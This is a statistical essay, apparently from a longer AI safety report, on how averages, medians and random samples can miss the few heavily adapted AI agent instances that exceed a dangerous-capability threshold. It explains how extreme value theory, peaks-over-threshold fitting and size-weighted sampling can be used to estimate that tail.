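In the example fleet, β is 0.5 and α is 1.5, so ξ is +1/3 on the odds scale, 0 on the log-odds scale and -1/3 on the bounded score. The share with odds above w is simply 0.001 × w^(-3). The following levels show what the three shapes mean in practice:

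| Share of instances above the level | Volume (hours) | Bounded score | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a thousand | 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| One in a million | 10,000 | 0.91 | 10 | 2.3 |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 |

The instances in each row are a thousand times rarer than those in the row before. From one row to the next, the odds grow tenfold and the log-odds rise by 2.3, while the bounded score rises by 0.41 and then by only 0.08. All three columns describe the same instances in the same order, so calling capability "heavy-tailed" is meaningful only if the scale is specified.

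The choice of scale can also change which of two improvements looks larger. In Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment, corrections helped Claude Sonnet 5 more than Mistral Large on the bounded success rate (a gain of 0.149 versus 0.106), but less on the log-odds scale, because Sonnet's odds of success doubled while Mistral's tripled.

The shape parameter ξ depends on the base model. With α at 1.5, the exponents from *EdgeBench* give values of ξ between 0.29 and 0.62 on the odds scale. The variance of the odds is infinite whenever ξ is 0.5 or more, which includes the upper end of this range.

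The sign of ξ depends on the power law for volume. If volume instead followed a lognormal distribution or a power law with an exponential cutoff, ξ would be 0 on all three scales.

The positive shape also requires measuring odds relative to the ceiling. Suppose an agent's success rate levels off at 0.6 however long it learns. Its score relative to the ceiling can approach 1, but its ordinary odds of success can never exceed 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The tail is then bounded on all three scales, with ξ = -β/α. Such a ceiling is realistic, since the fitted ceilings in *EdgeBench* are all between 34 and 63 out of 100. Those scores also include partial credit, so they are harder to read as probabilities of success.

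### Choosing a scale for dangerous capability

Changing the scale does not change which instances exceed a threshold. A score of 0.8, odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39 are the same level, and the same 16 instances are above it. The scale matters when a developer uses a sample to estimate how many instances exceed the threshold, describes how far above it an instance is, or decides where to set it.

The bounded score is a sensible choice if harm depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it is misleading for attacks with many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. Two agents that complete each step with probability 0.91 and 0.99 are only 0.08 apart on the bounded score, but the first finishes about 15 percent of such attacks and the second about 82 percent.

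Small differences can matter just as much at the bottom of the scale. If an attacker can try 500 times without being caught, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a 39 percent chance of at least one success. With a success rate of 1 in 100, the chance is above 99 percent. These two success rates look nearly the same on the bounded score, but log-odds show the difference because they spread out both ends of the scale.

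The odds scale is easier to interpret if task difficulty depends on length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each task as a contest between the model's skill and the task's difficulty. The chance of success is skill divided by the sum of skill and difficulty, so the odds are skill divided by difficulty. If difficulty is proportional to the time a task takes, an agent with ten times the odds on a given task can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. A heavy tail in odds would then mean a heavy tail in the length of task that instances can complete. Task length is probably the most useful scale for a threshold such as "can carry out a two-week network intrusion".

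The exact conversion from odds to task length is uncertain. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds are inversely proportional to task length. If they were instead inversely proportional to its square root, tenfold odds would correspond to tasks a hundred times as long.

A practical compromise is to set the threshold as a success rate on a named set of dangerous tasks and extrapolate in log-odds. Differences near the ceiling then stay visible, and if the log-sigmoid and the power law hold, the tail has the simple exponential form. The test must include tasks that the best instances still fail. An instance that passes every task has infinite estimated odds, mainly because the test is too easy.

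### From benchmark runs to a fleet

The derivation is exact, but its premises are untested on real fleets. The example's top instances have about 10,000 hours of adaptation, around 140 times the longest run in *EdgeBench*. Each of those runs also covered only one task, whereas a deployed instance has to recognise which of its past experience applies to new work. *EdgeBench* warns that its fitted ceilings hold only for the period measured, because longer work may make new approaches possible.

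The midpoint is just as uncertain as the ceiling. An instance in the example fleet needs 100 hours to reach half its ceiling, while the models in *EdgeBench* needed between 0.8 and 4.8 hours. If the midpoint were one hour, an instance would reach the threshold after 16 hours, and the number of instances exceeding it would rise from 16 to 15,625. The shape of the tail, ξ, would not change, because it depends only on β and α, so knowing ξ is not enough to know how many instances are dangerous.

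The learning curve can also change with a new base model. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, *EdgeBench* found that the gain over two hours grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. A curve measured on one generation of models could therefore badly underestimate the next generation's gains.

Skilled users may both adapt their instances more and get more from each hour. If an instance with v hours has learned as much as an ordinary one would in v^1.5 hours, the shape on the odds scale in the example fleet would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and 625 instances would exceed the threshold. It is also possible that heavy users get less from each hour, since some users accumulate hours because their agents keep failing. Jellyfish's data on developers, discussed earlier, show that very heavy token use can go with only modestly higher output.

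A curve fitted across users includes the effect of users' skill, which is right for estimating how capable today's most heavily adapted instances are. But it would mislead a developer who wanted to know what another 1,000 hours would do for a typical instance. That estimate needs a curve that follows a single instance over time.

Most adaptation may also be irrelevant to the dangerous skill. Tablan and colleagues ran every task once before repeating any, so the agent already had rules from earlier tasks in memory when it first attempted the later ones. Memory still made almost no difference on first attempts. The rules helped when a task was repeated, but apparently not on different tasks in the same bank. Huang and colleagues did find transfer to new tasks, but those tasks combined actions similar to the ones the agents had practised.

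The volume of relevant experience therefore matters most. If only one in 1,000 instances in the example fleet worked on computer security, and only that work improved the dangerous skill, the expected number of instances above the threshold would fall from 16 to 0.016. Security firms might use their agents far more heavily than most, which would raise the number.

A developer could measure the missing curve directly by choosing instances at several volumes and testing each on the same dangerous tasks with and without its memory, as described earlier. For fine-tuned instances, the developer would compare the instance with the original weights.

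Instances with the same volume of adaptation will differ in capability, so the developer should also fit a curve to the best performers at each volume. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the computing power used in a model's original training, fitting S-shaped curves to high quantiles of benchmark scores instead of the average. Curves fitted to older models mostly held for newer ones. The same method would work with hours of adaptation in place of computing power, provided the sample included enough instances with thousands of hours.

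## Why averages and medians mislead about the most capable instances

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 instances at random from the example fleet and tests each on the same dangerous tasks. The median score is about 0.112 of the ceiling and the mean about 0.127, both far below the capability threshold of 0.8. The developer concludes that the fleet is below the threshold, although about 16 of its million instances are above it.

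### Where the inference fails

The developer's argument has five steps:

1. The 1,000 instances are a random sample of the fleet.
2. The sample's mean and median are therefore close to the fleet's.
3. Both are far below 0.8.
4. A typical instance is therefore far below 0.8.
5. No instance is above 0.8.

The first four steps are sound. Scores in the example fleet have a standard deviation of 0.046, so the mean of 1,000 scores has a standard error of 0.0015, and the developer knows the fleet's mean to within about 0.003. But step 5 does not follow from step 4 without the further premise that no instance is far from typical, and a more precise estimate of the mean would not support that premise.

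The median and the mean put only loose limits on how many instances can score highly. With a median of 0.112, almost half the fleet could still score above 0.8. The mean gives a tighter limit through Markov's inequality. If scores can't be negative, the share at or above a level is at most the mean divided by that level. For a level of 0.8, the limit is 0.127/0.8, or 15.9 percent, which is 159,000 instances. Chebyshev's inequality, which also uses the standard deviation, lowers the limit to about 4,800.

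Anyone who concludes from these figures that no instance reaches the threshold is probably assuming that scores are normally distributed. The threshold is 14 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the best of a million instances would score about 0.35, but the one-in-a-million score in the example fleet is 0.91.

### What a clean random sample rules out

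The developer could point out that none of the 1,000 instances scored above 0.8. This is better evidence than the mean, because it concerns the threshold directly, but it is still weak. One instance in 64,000 exceeds the threshold, so the probability that a random sample of 1,000 misses them all is

(1 - 1/64,000)^1,000 = 0.984.

The developer was therefore almost certain to find no dangerous instances, even though the fleet contained some. The highest score in such a sample is typically about 0.53. The sample would need about 192,000 instances, almost a fifth of the fleet, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one above the threshold.

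Doctors face the same problem with rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that after n operations without a given complication, its rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, because the limit is the rate at which a series without the complication would have a one in 20 chance of occurring. If 1,000 tests produce no positive result, the limit is 0.3 percent, or 3,000 instances in a fleet of a million.

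Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can overstate how often unobserved effects occur. In the example fleet, the limit of 3,000 is almost 200 times the real number. The limit is the highest number that the test does not rule out, so a developer who reported it as an estimate would badly overestimate the real number rather than underestimate it.

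If only one instance exceeds the threshold, a random sample would need to contain 950,000 of the million instances to have a 95 percent chance of including it. It is then easier to work out which instances are likely to be the most capable and test those directly.

### When the sample mean is too low

In the example so far, the sample mean was accurate but the developer misused it. With heavy-tailed quantities, the sample mean itself is often wrong, usually too low. This problem affects hours of adaptation but not scores, which have a maximum.

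In the example fleet, the top 1,000 instances hold a tenth of the hours, but a random sample of 1,000 instances includes only one of them on average. Many samples include none and give a mean that is too low, while a few include an instance with thousands of hours and give a mean that is much too high. The sample mean is unbiased because these errors cancel over many samples, but a developer has only one sample.

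Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, simulated samples of 1,000 from a power law with a tail index (α) of 1.25 and found that about 80 percent of the sample means fell below the true mean. For large samples, the probability that the sample mean is too low approaches 1/α, which follows from a formula in *The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes*. With the example fleet's α of 1.5, about two-thirds of sample means are too low.

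Taleb also calculates how much of the true mean comes from values larger than any in the sample. For a power law, the expected share is

hidden share = Γ(2 - 1/α) × n^(1/α - 1),

where n is the sample size and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α at 1.5 and n at 1,000, the share is 0.89 × 0.1, or about 9 percent. For a normal distribution, it would be negligible beside ordinary sampling error.

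Natural gas leaks show the problem in real measurements. *Methane Leaks from Natural Gas Systems Follow Extreme Distributions* (Brandt, Heath and Cooley, 2016) collected about 15,000 measurements from 18 earlier studies. The largest 5 percent of leaks typically accounted for more than half of the leaked gas. A Pareto law with that concentration would have a tail index of about 1.3, a heavier tail than the example fleet's.

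Official inventories multiply the number of wells, or other sources, by an average emission per source. If the measurements behind that average miss the rare large leaks, the inventory is too low, a concern Mansfield (2015) also raised about oil and gas inventories. Large leaks are easy to miss. Studies that Brandt and colleagues reviewed found measurable leaks in only 0.5 to 2 percent of components, so the largest 5 percent of leaks come from at most one component in 1,000. A random check of 1,000 components would miss all of these large leaks at least a third of the time.

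Brandt and colleagues fitted lognormal distributions to 34 sets of measurements, each covering one type of device, and a statistical test rejected 33 of the fits. The fitted curves gave too little weight to the largest leaks. When the researchers resampled one of the data sets, its mean was still highly uncertain at 1,000 measurements. They also note that measuring on site requires the operating company's consent, and companies that volunteer may not be representative. A developer that tested only the instances of customers who agreed would have the same problem, since a firm with a valuable, heavily adapted instance has reasons to refuse.

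The methane inventory does require the mean, because the climate responds to total emissions. But a developer assessing a capability threshold would still be at step 4 even with a perfect estimate of the mean.

### The shadow mean

A heavier tail can make a finite mean appear infinite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, consider quantities with an upper limit so remote that the data never come near it. The observed values may follow a power law with a tail index below 1, which has no finite mean, but the limit makes the true mean finite. They call it the shadow mean because it is not immediately visible from the data.

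To estimate it, they replace each value y with

z = L - H × ln((H - y)/(H - L)),

where L is the lowest possible value and H the highest. Far below H, z is almost equal to y, so the transformation hardly changes the data. As y approaches H, z goes to infinity. The upper limit thus disappears, and they can fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the largest values of z. Converting the fitted curve back to the original units gives a distribution that ends at H, and they calculate the mean from that.

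Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 conflicts since the year 1. They rescaled deaths to today's population and set the upper limit at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths, the sample mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. With other cut-offs, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the sample mean. Raising the upper limit to 9 billion increased the shadow mean from 36.9 million to only 40.4 million.

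The choice of transformation is more open to doubt. *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), a reply to a later paper by Cirillo and Taleb on epidemics, objects that the formula imposes an arbitrary shape on the tail near the limit. Infinitely many other formulas would also end at H, each giving a different shadow mean. So the claim that the sample mean is too low seems safer than any particular ratio.

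A developer could use the same method for adaptation volume if the tail index is below 1. The upper limit would be the age of the product multiplied by the largest number of agents that one customer can run at once. This would give a better estimate of the fleet's total hours, but not the number of instances above a capability threshold.

### Stable medians and moving tails

A median can also stay roughly constant while the tail changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable.

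The change would hardly have shown up in the mean either. If the longest 0.1% of turns each became 20 minutes longer, the average turn would lengthen by only 1.2 seconds.

The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the user base doubled by mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions. Many new users joining can lower a high percentile even if the existing heavy users keep working the same way.

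Turn length doesn't measure adaptation or capability. A turn may be long because the task is large, the model is slow, or the user has stopped supervising it, and a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. The data are also per turn rather than per user, so one user could account for many of the longest turns. The data are useful here only as a real example of a distribution whose tail moved while its median didn't.

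The same study examined almost a million actions by agents on Anthropic's public interface and found that most were low-risk. It cautions that such averages can obscure the riskiest and most autonomous actions. Its method could also hide some of these, because the privacy rules exclude any group of similar actions that comes from too few customers. A dangerous use unique to one heavily adapted instance would therefore not appear in the results.

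### What averages are good for

Averages are the right measure for harms that add up across users. If instances average 0.02 harmful answers a month, a fleet of a million gives 20,000 a month, however unevenly those answers are spread. A developer deciding whether to fix such a fault needs that total and doesn't need to know how capable the top instance is.

Averages and medians also work well in fleets with little variation. If users can't save memories or skills and all receive the same weights, testing a few instances is nearly as good as testing every one. But the developer has to know from the product's design that the instances vary little, because a random sample can miss a few extreme instances and look just as uniform.

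Averages are also useful for comparing models. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had AI judges score the answers of 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. They compared each model's average harm score with its average over the worst 5 percent of prompts. They argue that averages conceal rare, severe failures but accept that averages are informative for coarse comparison. Their model-level results support the second claim better than the first, because the two measures rank the models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower overall average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 versus 0.46) but a somewhat higher average over the worst 5 percent (3.78 versus 3.50).

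That experiment varied the prompts and kept each model fixed, so it doesn't show that averages would rank fleets just as well when the instances differ because of their users.

### Most heavy users are benign

The people who adapt an AI system for thousands of hours are probably mostly programmers and businesses with ordinary work to do, which is a good reason to doubt that the top instances matter, even if the argument so far is correct. If one user in 10,000 intends serious misuse, and that intent is unrelated to adaptation, the expected number of such users among the 16 above the threshold is 0.0016.

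However, the objection is about the probability of misuse, whereas the threshold is about what a system can do. To estimate risk, a developer needs both, and merging them hides the assumption that intent and adaptation are unrelated. Someone planning an attack has a reason to adapt an instance for it. If the 100 ill-intentioned users in the fleet each had a 1 percent chance of reaching the threshold, the expected number of dangerous combinations would be one instead of 0.0016.

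Capability can also pass to someone with different aims. A thief may take over a benign user's account, or an employee may copy the account's memory into another instance. A user's good character is also little protection when an agent causes damage that the user never intended.

The claim that users are "mostly benign" has the same weakness as the mean score. It describes the typical user, so it would still be true if a few users were malicious.

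### The mean beyond a quantile

A common compromise is to average only the values above a high quantile. Banks apply this measure to losses and call it expected shortfall, and *SHARP* uses it to average over the worst 5 percent of prompts. A quantile alone ignores how extreme the values above it are, which *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) considers a serious deficiency. That paper compares several measures of financial risk and judges expected shortfall the best for practical use, although it is somewhat hard to estimate and check.

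In the example fleet, the mean beyond a quantile depends heavily on which quantile the developer chooses:

| Quantile | Instances above it | Score at the quantile | Mean score beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.99999 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Even the mean of the top 100 instances is below the threshold of 0.8, although 16 of them are above it. The mean beyond the 0.999 quantile also responds only weakly to changes at the very top. If those 16 instances each gained 0.05, it would rise by 0.0008.

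The scale matters here too. Abhishek and colleagues first expressed harm as a score between 0 and 1, but the worst-case averages of ten of their 11 models fell between 0.96 and 1, so they used a logarithmic scale to separate them. On a scale without an upper limit, expected shortfall may be infinite when the mean is infinite, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out. It is therefore useless for adaptation volume if the tail index is 1 or less.

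Checking an estimate of the measure takes a lot of data. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulated forecasts of heavy-tailed losses that were too low at the 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles. In most cases, detecting even quite large underestimates required a large sample, and in the worst case even 6,000 observations, the most the study allowed, were too few. Heavier tails required more data. A random sample of 1,000 instances from the example fleet contains, on average, one instance beyond the 0.999 quantile, so the developer would have only about one score to average.

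## Estimating the tail from scores above a threshold

A developer who tests 2,000 randomly chosen instances of the example fleet will probably see no score above the capability threshold. But the top 5 percent of the sample still contains 100 scores, and how quickly these thin out gives some indication of how common higher scores are. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the developer uses this information by choosing a high cut-off, fitting a curve to the amounts by which scores exceed it, and extending the curve past the highest score in the sample.

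Many curves would fit 100 scores about equally well. The reason for choosing the generalized Pareto distribution is a theorem that Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975.

### The theorem behind the method

Let X be the score of a randomly chosen instance, and F(x) the probability that X is at most x. The excess is the amount by which a score above the cut-off u exceeds it. The probability that an excess is at most y is

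F_u(y) = (F(u + y) - F(u))/(1 - F(u)).

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns this distribution as u rises towards the highest possible score, which may be infinite. For most familiar distributions F, the excesses come ever closer to a generalized Pareto distribution:

G(y) = 1 - (1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ),

or 1 - e^(-y/σ) when the shape ξ is 0. More exactly, there is a fixed ξ and, for each u, a positive scale σ(u), such that the largest gap between F_u(y) and G(y) at any y shrinks to zero. So whatever F looks like lower down, two numbers are enough to describe its upper tail approximately.

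The condition on F involves an older result, the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which is about maxima. Take the largest of n independent scores, subtract a constant b_n and divide by a positive constant a_n. If some choice of these constants makes the result settle into a fixed distribution (other than a single point) as n grows, that distribution must have the form

H(x) = exp(-(1 + ξx)^(-1/ξ)),

apart from a shift and a change of units, with exp(-e^(-x)) as the case for ξ = 0. The theorem on excesses holds exactly when the maxima settle in this way, and ξ is the same in both. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, gives the Fisher–Tippett theorem the same standing for extremes as the central limit theorem has for sums. Normal, lognormal, exponential, uniform and Pareto distributions all meet the condition. A distribution whose share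 above x falls only as 1/ln(x) does not, because its tail is too heavy for any ξ.

A developer could use the theorem on maxima directly by splitting the 2,000 scores into 20 groups of 100 and fitting H to the 20 group maxima. This discards useful data, since the second-highest score in one group may be higher than the best in another. Working with excesses keeps all of the top 100 scores.

Both theorems assume independent draws from one distribution, and copying memories between accounts breaks this assumption. If a firm copies one well-developed memory into 40 accounts and the accounts then diverge slightly, several high scores may come from the same history and so give the developer less evidence than the same number of independent scores would.

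### Three kinds of tail

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, in the same units as the scores. The shape ξ determines how the average excess changes as the cut-off rises. When ξ is below 1, the mean excess over a level v, at or above u, is

(σ + ξ(v - u))/(1 - ξ).

It grows with v in a heavy tail, stays constant in an exponential tail and shrinks in a bounded one.

Fire damage has a heavy tail, so an insurer who knows that a loss has passed a higher level should expect it to exceed that level by more. McNeil analysed 2,156 Danish fire insurance losses of more than a million kroner between 1980 and 1990. For the 109 losses above 10 million kroner, the fitted ξ was 0.50 and σ was 7.0 million. With these values, the formula gives an average excess of about 14 million kroner for losses above 10 million, and more than 50 million for losses above 50 million.

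The time spent waiting for a phone call can have an exponential tail. If calls to an office arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, someone who has already waited half an hour will still wait another ten minutes on average. Here σ is ten minutes and ξ is 0.

Human lifespan is the usual example of a bounded tail, although statisticians dispute it. In *Limits to human life span through extreme value theory*, Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan (2019) studied about 285,000 Dutch residents who died between 1986 and 2015 at the age of 92 or older. They concluded that lifespan has a finite upper limit for both men and women. They also found no sign that the limit had moved in those 30 years, although the number of people reaching 95 had almost tripled. Tilburg University's *The oldest human does not get any older* (2017) reports estimates from an earlier stage of the work of 115.7 years for women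 and 114.1 for men, though the true limits could be just above 120.

Robben and Kleinow (2026), in *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, fitted the same distribution to Belgians who lived past 100 and estimated a ξ of -0.135. For the largest group, widows of Belgian origin living in institutions, their fit implies an average of 1.9 more years of life at age 100, 0.7 at 110 and none at 115.6. This last age is the limit, which lies -σ/ξ above the cut-off because the expression in brackets in G(y) reaches zero there.

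### Choosing the scale

A developer has to choose a capability scale before fitting anything. An earlier section showed that, in the example fleet, ξ is +1/3 for odds, 0 for log-odds and -1/3 for the bounded score. The values for odds and log-odds hold above any cut-off, because the tails on those scales are exactly generalized Pareto. The value for the bounded score holds only close to the ceiling.

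The difference matters at the cut-offs a developer could use. The 95th percentile of the bounded score is 0.21, and a fit to the scores above it gives a ξ of about +0.1 instead of -1/3, because scores are still spreading out at this level and don't begin to bunch up until they pass 0.5. With this fit, the one-in-a-million instance would score above the ceiling, which is impossible.

Log-odds are therefore the best choice for this fleet. They can't produce an impossible score, and the fit doesn't depend on being near the ceiling. In a real fleet, the developer would have to check that the tail is close to generalized Pareto on the chosen scale. The developer would also have to estimate the ceiling to compute log-odds relative to it, and an error in that estimate distorts the highest scores most.

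### Choosing the cut-off

The theorem doesn't specify how high the cut-off should be. Setting it too low biases the estimates because the theorem doesn't yet apply, while setting it too high leaves too few scores for precise estimates.

To choose the cut-off, analysts usually start with two plots. The first shows the mean excess over each possible cut-off. Once the generalized Pareto distribution applies, this plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 - ξ), by the formula above. For the example fleet's log-odds, the line is flat at 1/3. The second plot shows the estimate of ξ at each cut-off. Excesses over a higher level v have the same ξ as those over u (only the scale changes, to σ + ξ(v - u)), so the estimates should level off. The analyst then takes the lowest cut-off above which the first plot is straight and the second is level, allowing for sampling error.

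The plots can support several answers. Scarrott and MacDonald (2012) applied them to daily rainfall at Fort Collins, Colorado, in *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification*. A cut-off of 0.395 inches left more than 1,000 wet days and gave a ξ of 0.21. At 0.85 inches ξ was 0.13, and at 1.2 inches, with 138 days left, it was 0.003. The usual guidelines could justify either the lowest or the highest cut-off, although the lowest implies a heavy tail and the highest an exponential one.

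Rules of thumb can also set how many scores to keep. For a sample of n = 2,000, keeping the top tenth leaves 200 scores, keeping √n leaves 45, and keeping n^(2/3)/ln(ln n) leaves 78. Scarrott and MacDonald consider fixed percentages inappropriate in theory, though common in practice, and could not find a formal derivation of the square-root rule.

The dispute over lifespan is mainly about the cut-off age. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the Dutch data in *Is there a cap on longevity?* and found that ξ rose steadily as they raised the cut-off, and seemed to be positive by 107. In their view, deaths at the lower ages dominated the fits of Einmahl and colleagues and made the tail look bounded. When they pooled data from several countries, the estimated limit was about 135 years with a cut-off of 105, about 147 with 108, and above 180, if finite at all, with 110.

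Belzile and colleagues concluded that remaining lifetime after age 109 is roughly exponential, with about a 50% chance of surviving each further year. Living to 130 would then be possible but extremely rare, since a 110-year-old's chance of doing so would be about the same as tossing 20 heads in a row.

Robben and Kleinow's more recent fits, with a cut-off of 100, again give a bounded tail. The curves match the data closely, and the 95 percent interval for the Belgian ξ is narrow, from -0.146 to -0.125. They report reaching the same conclusion with other cut-offs. But the interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the cut-off is high enough, and Belzile and colleagues had already argued that extrapolations from ages around 100 are untrustworthy. The new fits give median limits of 117.6 years for Belgium and 117.7 for the Netherlands, whereas Jeanne Calment of France lived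 to 122.

A developer could make the same mistake with AI instances. Suppose the log-odds in a fleet followed a normal distribution, as they would if adaptation volume were lognormal and the learning curve were a log-sigmoid. The correct limit for ξ is 0, but just above the 95th percentile the tail behaves as if ξ were -0.2. A fit there would wrongly imply that capability has a maximum.

Repeating the whole analysis at several cut-offs and reporting how much the answer changes is safer than relying on one. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) presents a method that chooses the cut-off automatically and repeats the choice on resampled data, so that the final intervals include uncertainty about the cut-off.

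### Fitting and extrapolating

The standard way to estimate ξ and σ is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. For k excesses y_1, ..., y_k, a computer searches for the ξ and σ that maximise

-k ln σ - (1 + 1/ξ) × (sum of ln(1 + ξy_i/σ)).

When ξ is above -0.5 and k is large, the estimates are approximately normal and the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. For the 109 Danish losses, this gives 0.14.

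Let ζ be the share of all scores above the cut-off. The fitted share above any higher level x is

ζ × (1 + ξ(x - u)/σ)^(-1/ξ).

Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives the level that a fraction p of instances exceed:

x_p = u + (σ/ξ)((ζ/p)^ξ - 1).

When ξ is 0, this becomes u + σ ln(ζ/p). When ξ is negative, no score can exceed u - σ/ξ.

For the Danish fires, the formula gives an estimate of 306 million kroner for the one-in-10,000 loss, more than the largest loss in the data, 263 million. Lowering the cut-off from 10 million to 4 million raises the estimate to 770 million. Leaving out only the largest loss lowers ξ from 0.50 to 0.39 and the estimate from 306 million to 201 million. McNeil therefore advises checking the largest observations carefully and warns against discarding them as outliers. For a developer, this means retesting the highest-scoring instances on fresh tasks, since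 a grading error in one of them could change the result more than dozens of errors in lower scores.

The data limit how low an extreme level can be much more tightly than how high, so its uncertainty is lopsided. A symmetric interval of two standard errors either side can be absurd, as the worked fit below shows. Profile likelihood gives a better interval. For each candidate value of the level, the developer finds the best-fitting ξ and σ that give that level. The 95 percent interval contains all candidates whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

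The same method works for the endpoint. The lower bound can't fall below the highest observed score, because a tail that ended below that score could not have produced it. Belzile and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of 513 lifetimes with a true limit of 124.3 years. The estimated limits tended to be too low, and their distribution had a long upper tail, so they expected symmetric intervals to perform extremely poorly.

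### A worked fit

In the example fleet, the share of instances with log-odds above x is 0.001 × e^(-3x). The 95th percentile is therefore at log-odds of -1.30, or a score of 0.21. A random sample of 2,000 has 100 scores above this cut-off, and their excesses in log-odds follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/3. The true values are thus ξ = 0 and σ = 1/3.

The developer does not know this and has to estimate both. With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so an estimate anywhere from -0.2 to +0.2 would be unsurprising. The table shows what different estimates imply for a fleet of a million, with σ held at 1/3:

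| Estimated ξ | One-in-a-million log-odds | One-in-a-million score | Highest possible score | Instances above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -0.2 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0 |
| -0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.91 | 1 | 16 |
| +0.1 | 5.20 | 0.99 | 1 | 135 |
| +0.2 | 11.5 | 0.99999 | 1 | 410 |

In the first row, the ratio ζ/p is 0.05 divided by one in a million, or 50,000. Raising this to the power -0.2 gives 0.115. The level is then -1.30 + (0.333/-0.2) × (0.115 - 1), or 0.17, which corresponds to a score of 0.54.

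Holding σ fixed exaggerates the differences somewhat. In a real fit, a low estimate of ξ tends to come with a high estimate of σ, because the two together have to match the same average excess. With ξ at -0.2, σ would typically be about 0.4. The one-in-a-million score is then 0.61 and the highest possible score 0.67, both still well below the threshold of 0.8.

A developer could seldom detect the error from the sample alone. The highest score in a sample is typically about 0.59, and only about one sample in five contains a score above 0.67. A developer with an unlucky sample could see that the fitted curve matches the data well and conclude that no instance can reach 0.8, even though 16 already have.

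A symmetric interval for the one-in-a-million log-odds would run from about -0.9 to 5.5, which corresponds to scores from 0.29 to 0.996. The lower end makes no sense, since the sample almost always contains several scores above 0.29. The upper end is close to the maximum score, and no way of calculating the interval rules out a value that high.

So 100 excesses are too few to determine how many instances lie above a threshold of 0.8, since they are compatible with both none and 400. A developer who estimates ξ to be near 0 should also expect more than 16 instances on average, because the count can fall by at most 16 if the true ξ is lower but can rise by hundreds if it is higher.

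The result is much more precise if the developer assumes that ξ is exactly 0 and estimates only σ. The 95 percent interval shrinks to 0.83 to 0.95 for the one-in-a-million score, and to 2 to 60 for the number of instances above the threshold. The developer would correctly conclude that some instances exceed 0.8. But Belzile and colleagues warn that fixing ξ this way risks greatly understating the uncertainty. The assumption follows from a log-sigmoid learning curve and a power law for volume, so it is only as well supported as those two are.

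When ξ has to be estimated, errors in the two directions also have different consequences. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) notes that overestimating the tail index, which makes the tail look too light, can understate extreme probabilities by orders of magnitude. The Hill estimator, introduced earlier for adaptation volumes, is likely to make this error for some distributions. The paper studies rescaled versions that rarely overestimate the index. A developer could similarly base decisions on the upper end of the interval for the number of dangerous instances, but with only 100 excesses this would raise an alarm for nearly every fleet, including many safe ones.

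### Weighting a sample that favours heavy users

Testing heavily adapted instances more often than others is the obvious way to get more high scores. Survey statisticians often do this by sampling in proportion to size, which here is an instance's volume. Each instance's chance of selection, its inclusion probability π, is then the sample size times its volume divided by the fleet's total volume.

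The example fleet has about 3 million hours, so in a sample of 2,000, an instance with v hours is selected with probability π of about v/1,500. A one-hour instance has one chance in 1,500 of selection, while every instance above 1,500 hours is certain to be selected. About 170 of the sampled instances would have more than 100 hours, compared with two in a simple random sample. The sample would include all 16 instances above the capability threshold, since each has at least 1,600 hours.

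Treating this sample as random would give badly wrong answers. Sixteen of 2,000 is 0.8 percent, which would imply 8,000 dangerous instances in the fleet. The estimated tail index of volume would be about 0.5 over most of the range, instead of 1.5. *Tail index estimation based on survey data* (Bertail, Chautru and Clémençon, 2015) found in simulations that ignoring the sampling plan generally biases tail estimates significantly.

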